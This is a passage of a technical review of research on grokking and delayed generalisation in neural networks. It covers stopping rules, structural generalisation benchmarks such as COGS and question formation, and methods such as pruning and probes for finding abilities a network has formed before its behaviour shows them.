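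Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. If the correct answer's logit is 17 higher than another's, the other answer contributes only e⁻¹⁷ (about 0.00000004) times as much as the correct one, and the computer rounds this away. When this happens to every wrong answer, the calculated loss and the slope for the correct answer are both exactly zero, which is called softmax collapse. Networks that had begun to generalise stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers.

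Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

If the correct answer has a logit of 20 and the only wrong answer has a logit of 0, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while StableMax gives it about 4.5%. Networks trained with StableMax grokked without weight decay.

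The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the slope g that lies along the current weights w:

g⊥ = g − [(w · g)/(w · w)] w

The update can then change the direction of the weights but cannot simply scale them up. Networks trained this way generalised without a long period of overfitting first, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Scaling up the logits therefore seems to cause the delay, and the rounding that follows can make the failure to generalise permanent.

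This also helps explain why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. They used squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot the target and so doesn't reward scaling them up indefinitely. Rounding may also cause "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during runs without weight decay, which earlier researchers had proposed as a cause of grokking. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows that these spikes disappear in 64-bit arithmetic.

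### Predicting the delay

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied tasks based on mathematical groups, such as modular addition. They used the task's symmetry to calculate in advance a limited set of directions, called a subspace, that the solution needs. A network restricted to that subspace generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training data. When they removed the subspace instead, accuracy stopped at a ceiling they had calculated beforehand. On these tasks, most of the delay in generalising is spent searching for the right directions.

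Other theoretical work predicts how long generalisation will lag behind memorisation. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes simple models in which the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem determine the delay. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) derives how the delay varies with the learning rate, batch size and regularisation strength. A single formula may not suit every case, though. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

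In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tested a measure meant to warn during training that generalisation is coming. The measure, also called ILDR, is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes divided by the average squared spread within each class, computed from the network's internal features for held-out examples. A rise to 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 counts as a warning. On multiplication modulo 97, the warning came before validation accuracy reached 95% in all eight runs, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). A signal based on the total size of the weights came about 450 steps after accuracy reached that level. On permutations, ILDR's warning came 14,800 steps early and the weight-size signal 12,600 steps early, so ILDR's advantage was small. ILDR also needs labelled held-out data, and in the eight multiplication runs its warning came with only about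 a fifth of the wait left.

More data usually shortens the delay, but So, Lee and No (2026) found an exception in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. They trained small transformers on the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to line up DNA sequences. Given two five-letter strings, the network had to output a 6 × 6 table of scores, and an answer counted only if all 36 entries were right. Generalisation took the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, and larger datasets took longer. They found no such slowdown with three-digit multiplication.

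To separate learning the rule from memorising, one experiment added four random binary digits to the end of each answer. With larger datasets, the networks fitted the tables before they had memorised these digits. Memorisation therefore does not always come first, and partly learning the rule can help a network fit its training data.

Simpler experiments on rows of binary cells suggest why more data can slow learning. Small samples contain accidental patterns, such as one output being slightly more common than another, which can help the network start learning the rule. These patterns fade as the sample grows. When So and colleagues deliberately added such biases to the training data, networks generalised sooner, even though the validation data had no bias.

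### Objections to drawing wider conclusions

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is an edge case of little practical concern. It mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the datasets grow. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required unusually large starting weights.

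Grokking occurs in a wide variety of models. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Grokking is therefore not unique to transformers, though these results are weak evidence of how often it happens in practical training. Jeffares and van der Schaar see broader value in the related finding that robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy can improve after validation accuracy levels off. Late out-of-distribution gains of this kind are called structural grokking.

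A second objection is that accuracy can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, because it counts an answer as wrong until the correct answer's score passes all the others. Kumar and colleagues add that for tasks with numerical outputs, the choice of how close an output must be to count as correct can produce a misleading curve. The choice of metric may explain much of the jump's sharpness, but it doesn't explain the delay, which also shows in the loss. In Power and colleagues' division run, validation loss was still rising long after the network had fitted its training data.

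The delay also depends on tuning. *Position* calls grokking a special case of poor initialisation and lists ways to remove it, including smaller starting weights. Prieto and colleagues removed it by changing only the input, replacing the usual code for each number, a list of 113 digits with a single 1, with a random code of 14 binary digits. This made the data harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together. The stopping rule therefore matters most when other choices make memorisation easy, and a developer who doesn't know which choices do this can still stop training too early.

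### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed there, then paired groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and science. In the paired groups they plotted, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking because different groups improved at different times rather than all at once.

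This is weak evidence that the model grokked. Li and colleagues mainly studied questions that the model ended up answering correctly every time, so a rise was bound to appear somewhere. OLMoE also trained on most passages only about once, and the loss on a passage could level off before the model had trained on it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone.

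Muckatira and colleagues avoided the fine-tuning by testing grammar directly. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on web text and checked whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They divided the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six grammatical patterns that met their selection criteria, the 60-million-weight model reached 80% accuracy sooner on phrases that had appeared than on phrases that had not.

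Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced so large a gap, but phrases found in the training text may still be easier for other reasons, such as containing more common words. The whole experiment also took place early in training, while the models were still improving quickly. It shows that models can learn familiar examples first, which is a much weaker result than a model staying at chance on new examples after it has mastered the old ones.

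Varma and colleagues suggest why large language models might not show a clear jump. Modular addition has one efficient solution that networks learn slowly and one inefficient solution that they learn quickly, with nothing in between. Language draws on many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and the circuits for these skills probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Many small delays at different times would add up to a smooth curve. No one has yet shown that ordinary language-model pretraining produces the full pattern seen in small tasks.

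### When a stopping rule misses the general solution

The division run shows how much depends on which score the rule uses:

| Stopping rule | Where it would end the division run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect training accuracy | Before step 1,000 | Memorisation only |
| Patience of a few thousand steps on validation loss | Soon after the loss starts rising, near step 100 | Memorisation at best |
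| Fixed budget of 100,000 steps | Step 100,000 | Almost no generalisation |
| 99% validation accuracy | Close to step 1,000,000 | General solution |

Early stopping on validation accuracy would also fail if its patience were shorter than the long plateau. Training until accuracy on held-out data is high would work if the developer could wait long enough. The risk is that the developer stops once training accuracy is adequate, or treats a flat validation score as final.

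A stopping rule misses a general solution only under certain conditions. The dataset must be large enough for the network to learn the general solution eventually, but small enough for it to memorise the data first. The starting weights, output scale or input encoding must make memorising easy. Something must also keep changing the network after it fits the data, such as weight decay or a loss whose gradient has not been rounded to zero. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise together, so there is little delayed generalisation to miss. Below the critical dataset size, training for longer doesn't produce a general solution.

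A developer cannot tell which of these cases applies from the accuracy curve alone. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million weights that reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction. After 1.5 million training steps, it still answered all 40 held-out problems combining 5 and 7 incorrectly.

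## Tests of training beyond saturated accuracy

In the grokking experiments, low held-out accuracy showed that the network had not yet generalised. Once a network scores near 100% on held-out data of the same kind as its training data, that measure can't show whether more training would improve generalisation. Several experiments have compared stopping at that point with training for longer by testing the networks on inputs of a different kind.

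### Early stopping on COGS

In the COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "The puppy slept" states that there is a puppy and that it slept. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol. A separate generalisation set tests 21 systematic gaps in the training set. For instance, the name Lina appears in training as a subject ("Lina gave the bottle to John") but never as an object ("A cat rolled Lina"). Kim and Linzen's transformers did very well on ordinary test sentences but averaged only 35% on the generalisation set.

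*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traced much of this failure to early stopping. The original rule allowed training to continue for five checks, 500 steps apart, without improvement on ordinary validation data. Any reasonable network soon gets nearly all of that data right, so training ends early. When Csordás and colleagues disabled only early stopping in the original code, generalisation accuracy rose to 65%. It reached 81% after they also changed how the network scales its input codes, fixed the learning rate and removed label smoothing, a technique that discourages full confidence in any answer.

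After 50,000 steps, three ways of scaling the input codes all produced 100% accuracy on in-distribution validation data, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set.

The size of the gain from longer training alone is uncertain, because the early-stopped networks varied so much. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, from 1 to 2 in the original code reduced accuracy to 2.5%. The 81% result is more secure, because Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, trained transformers for a fixed 300 epochs without early stopping and averaged 81.3% over 20 seeds. Their LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, averaged 32.1% after a fixed 200 epochs. Kim and Linzen's better LSTM had scored 32% with early stopping, so longer training doesn't seem to have helped LSTMs.

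Gains on a second benchmark, PCFG, are harder to attribute to longer training. In PCFG, networks carry out chains of list operations, such as copying a list and then reversing it. Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 epochs instead of the 25 in earlier work. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer chains and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of operations. They credit the extra epochs, but they had also changed the scaling of the input codes. With the earlier scaling, their long runs averaged 47% on longer chains and varied widely.

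### New words and new structures

The improvement on COGS was also narrower than the overall score suggests. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) divides the COGS tests into lexical ones, which put words into familiar structures where they have not appeared before, and structural ones, which use sentence structures absent from training. Wu and colleagues list how Csordás and colleagues' network did on each:

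| Test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (18 types) | "A cat rolled Lina" | 95% |
| A phrase modifying the subject, when training had it only on objects | "The cake on the table burned" | 0% |
| Clauses nested more deeply than in training | "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted" | 0% |
| Phrases nested more deeply than in training | "in the bottle in the box on the floor" | 0% |

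Longer training therefore helped the network use words in new positions but not interpret new structures. Making the network bigger did not help with new structures either. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites work in which transformers with up to 32 layers still scored near 0% on these tests.

Part of the failure comes from the notation. COGS formulas number each variable by its word's position in the sentence, so a new structure can require numbers in unfamiliar places. One wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. Wu and colleagues rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, and even basic networks then got some of the structural tests right. A 0% score on COGS is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about structure.

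### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used a simpler test of structure. A network receives a statement and has to turn it into a question. English does this by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front. Two rules fit all the questions in the training data:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
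- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. This is the correct rule in English.

In the training questions, the subject never has a relative clause (a part beginning with "who" or "that"), so the first auxiliary always belongs to the main clause. The rules give different answers for a sentence such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where "doesn't" comes first but belongs to the relative clause.

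| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does see the dogs that don't wait | Does my walrus see the dogs that don't wait? | Does my walrus see the dogs that don't wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

A network that follows either rule can score 100% on ordinary test data, but on sentences like the last one, the linear rule gives 0% accuracy and the hierarchical rule gives 100%. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. In most of their network designs, the first word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score shows that a network followed the linear rule rather than making some other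 error.

In a companion task, tense inflection, the network changes a past-tense sentence into the present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule matches the verb to the subject and gives "smiles", while the linear rule matches it to the nearest noun and gives "smile". The training sentences again fit both rules, because their two nouns are either both singular or both plural.

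McCoy and colleagues tested several kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word, and trained each from 100 random starting points. The rule a network learned depended on its design and sometimes on its starting point. In one design, accuracy on the new questions ranged from 17% to 90% across starting points. Later studies found that transformers nearly always followed the linear rule, but those studies stopped training when validation accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off.

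### Structural grokking

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training transformers after their accuracy had saturated. They used both of McCoy and colleagues' tasks and a third in which the network has to close nested brackets of 20 types in arrangements absent from training. They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers from ten seeds each, for 300,000 steps on the language tasks and 400,000 on the bracket task.

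On all three tasks, accuracy on new structures kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off, which is why they named the effect structural grokking. For the two language tasks, they compared each run at the point where early stopping would have ended it with the same run at the end. The figures below are averages over ten seeds at the best depth:

| Task | New structures, at early stopping | New structures, at the end |
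|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Below 40% | Just under 90% |
| Tense inflection | Below 50% | Just under 80% |

This is the most direct evidence that stopping training once accuracy is adequate can prevent a capability from forming. Both measurements come from the same runs, so they differ only in how long the network had trained.

Longer training worked only at some network depths. Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten seeds ever passed 80% accuracy on new structures. On both language tasks, most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve, so their networks might have failed even with more training.

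To find out what distinguished the successful depths, Murty and colleagues measured how well a tree-shaped calculation, which combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, could approximate each network's internal calculation. All the networks became more tree-like during training, and the trees were close to the correct grammar even in networks that failed the test. The depth that generalised best was also the most tree-like. The weights grew at every depth, so their size did not distinguish the successful depths from the others.

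*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested a network on questions that join two facts, such as where a film's director was born. The network had fitted its training answers by about 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, every correct answer to an unfamiliar combination went through the linking item (here, the director) in the middle layers. The later grokking phase gradually brought more facts into this process. Longer training may therefore work partly by extending a method the network already has to more facts.

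### Why some runs never settle

Even at a suitable depth, some runs fail. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, repeated the two language tasks with 50 seeds and 300,000 steps. On the original question data, every run had learned the linear rule by the time the training loss levelled off, so it scored 0% on the new structures. Accuracy on the new structures then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely between checkpoints and never settled. Accuracy on familiar sentences was steady throughout.

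Qin and colleagues measured these swings by total variation, the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, or about 150 per run. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.6. In their experiments on the mix of training sentences, the stable runs all ended near 0% or 100%. Intermediate scores came from runs that were still switching between the rules.

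The cause lay in the statements that the network has to copy unchanged, a task it learns alongside forming questions. These statements can be center-embedded, with a relative clause in the middle of the main clause ("My walrus who doesn't sing does move"), or right-branching, with any such clause at the end. Copying a center-embedded statement does not show which auxiliary to move in a question. But to predict its words well, the network has to match each verb to its own subject despite the relative clause in between, which is easier if it represents the sentence as a tree.

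Qin and colleagues changed only the statements to be copied and kept all the question examples:

- With no center-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, even after 300,000 steps.
- With only center-embedded statements, most seeds learned it.
- With a mixture, more runs were unstable. Making just 1% of the statements right-branching sharply reduced the chance of learning the hierarchical rule.

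The outcome also depended on how many distinct grammatical structures the center-embedded statements had. With fewer than 5, networks memorised those structures and applied the hierarchical rule only to similar sentences. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking depends on competition between the two kinds of statement. Without it, networks learned one rule or the other straight away. Better data can therefore replace very long training, but longer training cannot make up for data that do not favour representing structure. Pretraining on ordinary text seems to have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues cite work in which networks pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children formed questions hierarchically after fine-tuning. They also cite a comparison in which only networks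 trained to predict every word generalised this way, so the training objective matters too.

### When the training data contradict the shortcut

In McCoy and colleagues' tasks, no training question contradicts the wrong rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) studied training data in which some examples do. They trained networks to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, checking whether the largest number was odd or even gave the right answer. In the other 10%, this shortcut gave the wrong answer. For example, the largest of 3, 8, 14, 5 and 1 is even, but their sum, 31, is odd.

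A network that uses the shortcut gets 90% of its training examples right, so a 90% accuracy threshold would stop training once the network had learned the shortcut. Chou and Hoang trained for 15,000 epochs and counted a run as successful if it ever got all 2,048 examples that contradict the shortcut right. Among transformers with two layers and two attention heads (the parts that gather information from other positions), 23 of 30 seeds succeeded. With one layer, 0 of 30 seeds succeeded with one head and 1 of 30 with two.

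A possible explanation is that cross-entropy gives little influence to examples the shortcut already handles confidently, so examples that contradict the shortcut dominate the updates. By the end of training, the contradicting examples produced about 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the rest, depending on the design. Chou and Hoang describe this as a correlation and did not test it with an intervention.

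More examples that contradicted the shortcut did not always help. When half of the training examples contradicted it, the shortcut was no more accurate than guessing, yet none of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks learned the true rule. Making a wrong rule fail on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right one, at least on a task this hard.

Some networks learned the rule and then lost it. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 seeds reached a perfect score on the contradicting examples, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance. Stopping those 15 runs at the right moment would have preserved the capability.

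### Fine-tuned language-model agents

The networks in these experiments were small and trained from scratch. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it to act in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions and types commands. The training data covered three types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. The unseen types were heating an object, cooling one and placing two objects.

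Training ran for 50 epochs with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and the agent was tested regularly. The validation loss reached its lowest point within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Success on both new examples of the familiar task types and the unseen types often kept improving long after that. In several settings, the best result on unseen types came near the end of training. The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks.

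Loss and accuracy can rise together, as they did in Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run and in Csordás and colleagues' experiments on COGS. On ALFWorld, loss and success can also diverge because the loss measures how well the model predicts an expert's commands, whereas success depends on whether the agent completes the task.

This experiment shows that a patience rule based on validation loss can end training too soon. It is weaker evidence about training after accuracy saturates, because the agents were still improving on familiar tasks. Pretraining may also have given the model much of what it needed for the unseen tasks, in which case fine-tuning only made existing abilities easier to use. The improvement was also unsteady, with success dropping sharply at some late checkpoints.

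High accuracy on familiar tasks was again a poor predictor of accuracy on unseen ones. After 10 epochs, another model, Ministral 3-8B, completed 98.6% of tasks of familiar types but only 34.4% of tasks of unseen types. Giving it relevant past examples during both training and testing raised its completion rate on unseen types to 88.5%. As in Qin and colleagues' experiments, better information could greatly improve performance without very long training.

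### Choosing when to stop

If accuracy on new structures swings while accuracy on familiar ones stays at 100%, a developer cannot use the familiar test to choose a checkpoint. Choosing by the generalisation test would inflate the final score. Some of the results above have a version of this problem. Murty and colleagues report results at their best depth, and for their inverted U they count any seed that ever passed 80%, even if its accuracy later fell. Chou and Hoang count a network as successful if it gets every contradicting example right at any recorded epoch.

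Training for a long, fixed budget avoids choosing among checkpoints, but if training is unstable, the final checkpoint may happen to perform poorly. Csordás and colleagues instead recommend separate validation and test sets for generalisation, with the test set harder than the validation set. COGS and PCFG had no such validation set, so Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalisation test set itself to find out how early stopping affected the results.

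Two later methods use out-of-distribution data to choose a checkpoint. *Neural Coherence* (2025) uses a few examples from the new task. On average, its chosen checkpoints performed better than those chosen by early stopping based on ordinary validation data, and came closer to the best checkpoint available. It rarely made performance notably worse. *SuperValid* (2026) measures a language model's loss on validation text chosen to differ from its training data. Across three models with different designs and training data, this loss tracked scores on CEval, a set of exam questions, better than ordinary validation loss did.

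Both methods require the developer to know in advance what kind of new input matters. A validation set of questions about walruses who don't sing can show when a network has learned the hierarchical rule, but it can't detect a capability that nobody thought to test.

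## Abilities present inside a network before its behaviour shows them

A network may have an ability that its behaviour does not show. For example, at epoch 9,000, Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network contained most of the rotation method but still failed on new sums. Stopping training early could therefore prevent an ability from forming, or only prevent the network from using it. Researchers try to tell which has happened by changing or bypassing part of the trained network and checking whether the ability appears.

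### Pruning for subnetworks

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden abilities in transformers learning to form questions. As in the work on structural grokking, the training questions fitted both the linear rule and the hierarchical rule, and the transformers succeeded on new structures only late in training.

Each network had six layers with eight attention heads in each, or 48 heads in total. Ahuja and colleagues searched for subnetworks, meaning subsets of these heads that follow one rule by themselves. The search has four steps:

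1. Freeze every weight in the trained network and give each head a gate, which either passes on the head's output or replaces it with zero.
2. Treat each gate as open with some probability, so that gradient descent has a smooth quantity to adjust.
3. For 10,000 steps, adjust these probabilities to lower the loss on the first word of the question, with a penalty for open gates.
4. Finish with every gate fully open or fully closed.

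The result is the original network with some heads switched off. Ahuja and colleagues ran three versions of the search on a network that had trained for 15,000 steps:

| What the search aimed for | Accuracy on new structures |
|---|---|
| No search (full network) | 30% |
| Low loss on the ordinary training data | 23% |
| Low loss on 100 examples with new structures | 100% |
| Low loss on the training data and high loss on examples with new structures | 0% |

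The subnetwork in the last row still got every familiar sentence right, so it followed the linear rule. The same network therefore contained a working version of each rule, but its overall output was a poor mixture of the two.

Repeating the searches on checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps revealed a linear-rule subnetwork at about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one at about 9,000, when the full network scored only 5% on new structures. Both were still present late in training, after the full network had moved towards the hierarchical rule. Much of the delay in structural grokking may therefore be the time the hierarchical subnetwork takes to outweigh the linear one.

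### Whether the search supplies the ability

The search that produced the hierarchical subnetwork used 100 examples of the kind of sentence the full network was getting wrong, so it might have created the hierarchical rule rather than found it. The 48 gates, each open or closed, allow 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) subnetworks, and one of them might follow the rule by luck. The gate settings hold only 48 bits, so the search can't have memorised the answers to the 10,000 test sentences, but it could have combined heads in a useful way that training had not.

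Ahuja and colleagues ran several controls that bear on this:

- In networks with random weights, none of the three searches succeeded.
- When they added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear-rule subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings.
- When they instead added examples that fitted only the linear rule, they could no longer find a hierarchical subnetwork.

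The last control is the most informative because that network had also learned to copy statements with the difficult structures, and the search had the same kind of help from test examples. If the search could assemble the hierarchical rule from general knowledge of sentences, it should have succeeded there too.

Failing to find a subnetwork is weaker evidence than finding one. Networks with one head per layer averaged about 70% on new structures, so they had the ability, yet the searches generally found neither subnetwork in them. These networks had only six heads in total, which gave 64 possible subsets, and switching off heads could not isolate the ability.

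### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Researchers can also look for a hidden ability by attaching a probe, a simple classifier that works from a network's internal features. Building the probe from the training data alone can avoid the problem of test examples. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) did this in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, using image classifiers that had memorised wrong labels. At their highest level of partial corruption, each training image had an 80% chance of being given a random label. With ten classes, some random labels were correct by chance, so about 72% of the images ended up with wrong labels.

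For each label, the probe takes the features of all the training images with that label and finds the main directions in which they vary. It gives a new image the label whose directions lie at the smallest angle to that image's features. On MNIST, the probe classified over 80% of test images correctly, compared with 34% for the network itself. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were about 75% and 25%.

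The probe used only the corrupted labels, but these still contain useful information. Among the images labelled "3", about 28% really are threes, while each other digit makes up only about 8%. A probe that summarises the whole group can pick up this excess of threes, while a network that fits every label individually also learns the errors. Ketha and Ramaswamy used test accuracy to choose the best layer to report, which slightly overstates the probe's accuracy.

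A related objection is that the probe itself does the learning. A follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), applied the same probe to untrained networks with random weights. The probe usually did better on trained networks, but on MNIST with 80% corruption it did better on the untrained one. The gap between 80% and 34% is therefore poor evidence that training had created a hidden ability.

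They also built a simpler probe with a single direction for each label and replaced the weights of the network's last layer with these directions. In most cases this raised the network's test accuracy without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested. The probe did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in every comparison but one. This is stronger evidence that the earlier layers had learned something the last layer was not using.

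Probes built with the correct labels are harder to interpret. Ketha and Ramaswamy used such probes on a network trained on entirely random labels and reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, although the network itself did no better than chance. Much of that accuracy may have come from the correct labels used to build the probes.

Here, unlike in the question-formation experiments, longer training hid an ability that had been visible. Early in training, the probe's and the network's accuracy generally rose together. Then, as the network memorised the wrong labels, its accuracy fell much further than the probe's. On MNIST, the best early checkpoint scored over 90% even with 80% label corruption, so early stopping would have kept the ability visible.

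### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, used a similar division to study grokking. They write a network as

f(x) = Wφ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation, the list of features that reaches the last layer, and W is the readout, the weights that turn those features into scores. A network can have a useful representation and a poor readout.

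They measured the representation with a linear probe and by its critical dimension. For the probe, they froze φ and fitted a new W to the network's own training examples, with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which they could project the features and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate.

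On modular addition, permutations and the parity of three hidden bits, the critical dimension started falling well before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and network, about 5–50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test examples came before the jump in accuracy. Meanwhile, the readout shifted in favour of the training examples. This bias was much smaller in control runs with settings that did not produce grokking.

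These results count against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich explanation, in which the features barely change until grokking begins. They also suggest that a network stopped just before the jump has a partly formed ability. Ahuja and colleagues' finding is stronger, because their subnetworks already followed the hierarchical rule perfectly.

The same measurements can show when a delay comes from an unusual set-up. In Liu and colleagues' grokking experiment on MNIST, which used 1,000 training images and very large starting weights, the representation got worse during the delay. Accuracy later rose to only about 80%, partly because the representation recovered. With ordinary starting weights and more images, the damage and the delay disappeared.

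Chou and colleagues found a similar problem in epoch-wise double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. They produced the effect by mislabelling some CIFAR-10 images, and it disappeared without the wrong labels. On correctly labelled images, the linear probe was more accurate than the network's own readout. The classes also became harder to separate while test accuracy was falling, so the readout did not account for all of the decline.

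### Hidden capabilities in image generation

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to generate pictures from descriptions. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested it on small blue ones. They tracked its progress in "concept space", where each axis stands for one property, such as colour or size. Early in training, the model responded to requests for small blue circles with something close to a class it had already seen. Later, its path through concept space turned sharply towards the correct combination.

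They tried three ways of getting a small blue circle from each checkpoint, in five runs:

| Method | When it began to work |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | About 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Adding the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity | About 6,000 steps in all runs |
| Asking for an exaggerated blue | About 6,000 steps in all runs |

Neither of the special methods changes the model's weights. Both failed before about 6,000 steps, so pushing the model towards blue was not enough by itself. Park and colleagues also inserted the final model's prompt-processing component into earlier checkpoints. In cases where the final model responded to ordinary prompts, this made ordinary prompts work from about the same step as the special methods. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

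More training does not always make this connection. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the model did not learn to produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt within two million steps, though changing its internal activity produced them from about step 500,000. Park and colleagues graded the pictures with classifiers trained only on the familiar combinations, which weakens the evidence. The main experiments also used very simple images, so they provide little evidence of how often large models have abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

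### Overtrained mice

Something similar may happen in animals. *Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025), by the group that proposed the lazy-to-rich explanation, reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to pick out one mixture of three chemicals from hundreds of other smells. The mice reached near-ceiling performance after about eight days and then practised for another 18.

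During those extra days, a simple decoder became better at using neural activity in the piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smell, to classify whether a mouse was smelling the target. The researchers fitted the decoder to some trials and tested it on others. The margin between target and non-target smells also grew. In three of the four mice, the average responses to the two became much more opposed, with the correlation in one mouse going from −0.04 to −0.49. In the fourth, the correlation weakened slightly, from −0.18 to −0.11.

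Randomly generated firing rates served as a control, and for these the correlation typically stayed within a few hundredths of zero. The separation was therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this control does not show that the extra practice caused it. The recordings were noisy and covered only about 20 neurons per session. The mice also still made occasional mistakes, which could have kept driving learning.

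Kumar and colleagues tested the cause more directly in an artificial network trained on a similar task. With cross-entropy loss, the network's accuracy on difficult new smells jumped long after it had mastered the training smells. With hinge loss, which eventually goes flat, this accuracy stopped improving about when the training loss levelled off.

In the overtraining reversal effect, animals that practise a task past mastery learn its opposite faster. Psychologists dispute how general the effect is. Kumar and colleagues showed that in a simple two-layer network, longer training on the original task strengthens features that the reversed task can reuse. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how quickly they learn another task.

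### What an early-stopped network lacks

A network that fails a test in ordinary use lacks the behaviour, but researchers who claim that it also lacks the ability need to state which other methods they tried. At 9,000 steps, the question-forming network failed on almost all new structures, yet someone with 100 suitable examples could have extracted a subnetwork that handled all of those structures. The same search failed at earlier checkpoints, which suggests that the rule had not yet formed, although it could have been spread across the network in a way the search missed.

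When a network shows an ability only under a special method, researchers also need to try the method on a comparison network, ideally one of the same design whose training would not have produced the ability. Otherwise, they cannot rule out that the method taught the network something new. The same problem affects the debate over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out those a pretrained model already has.

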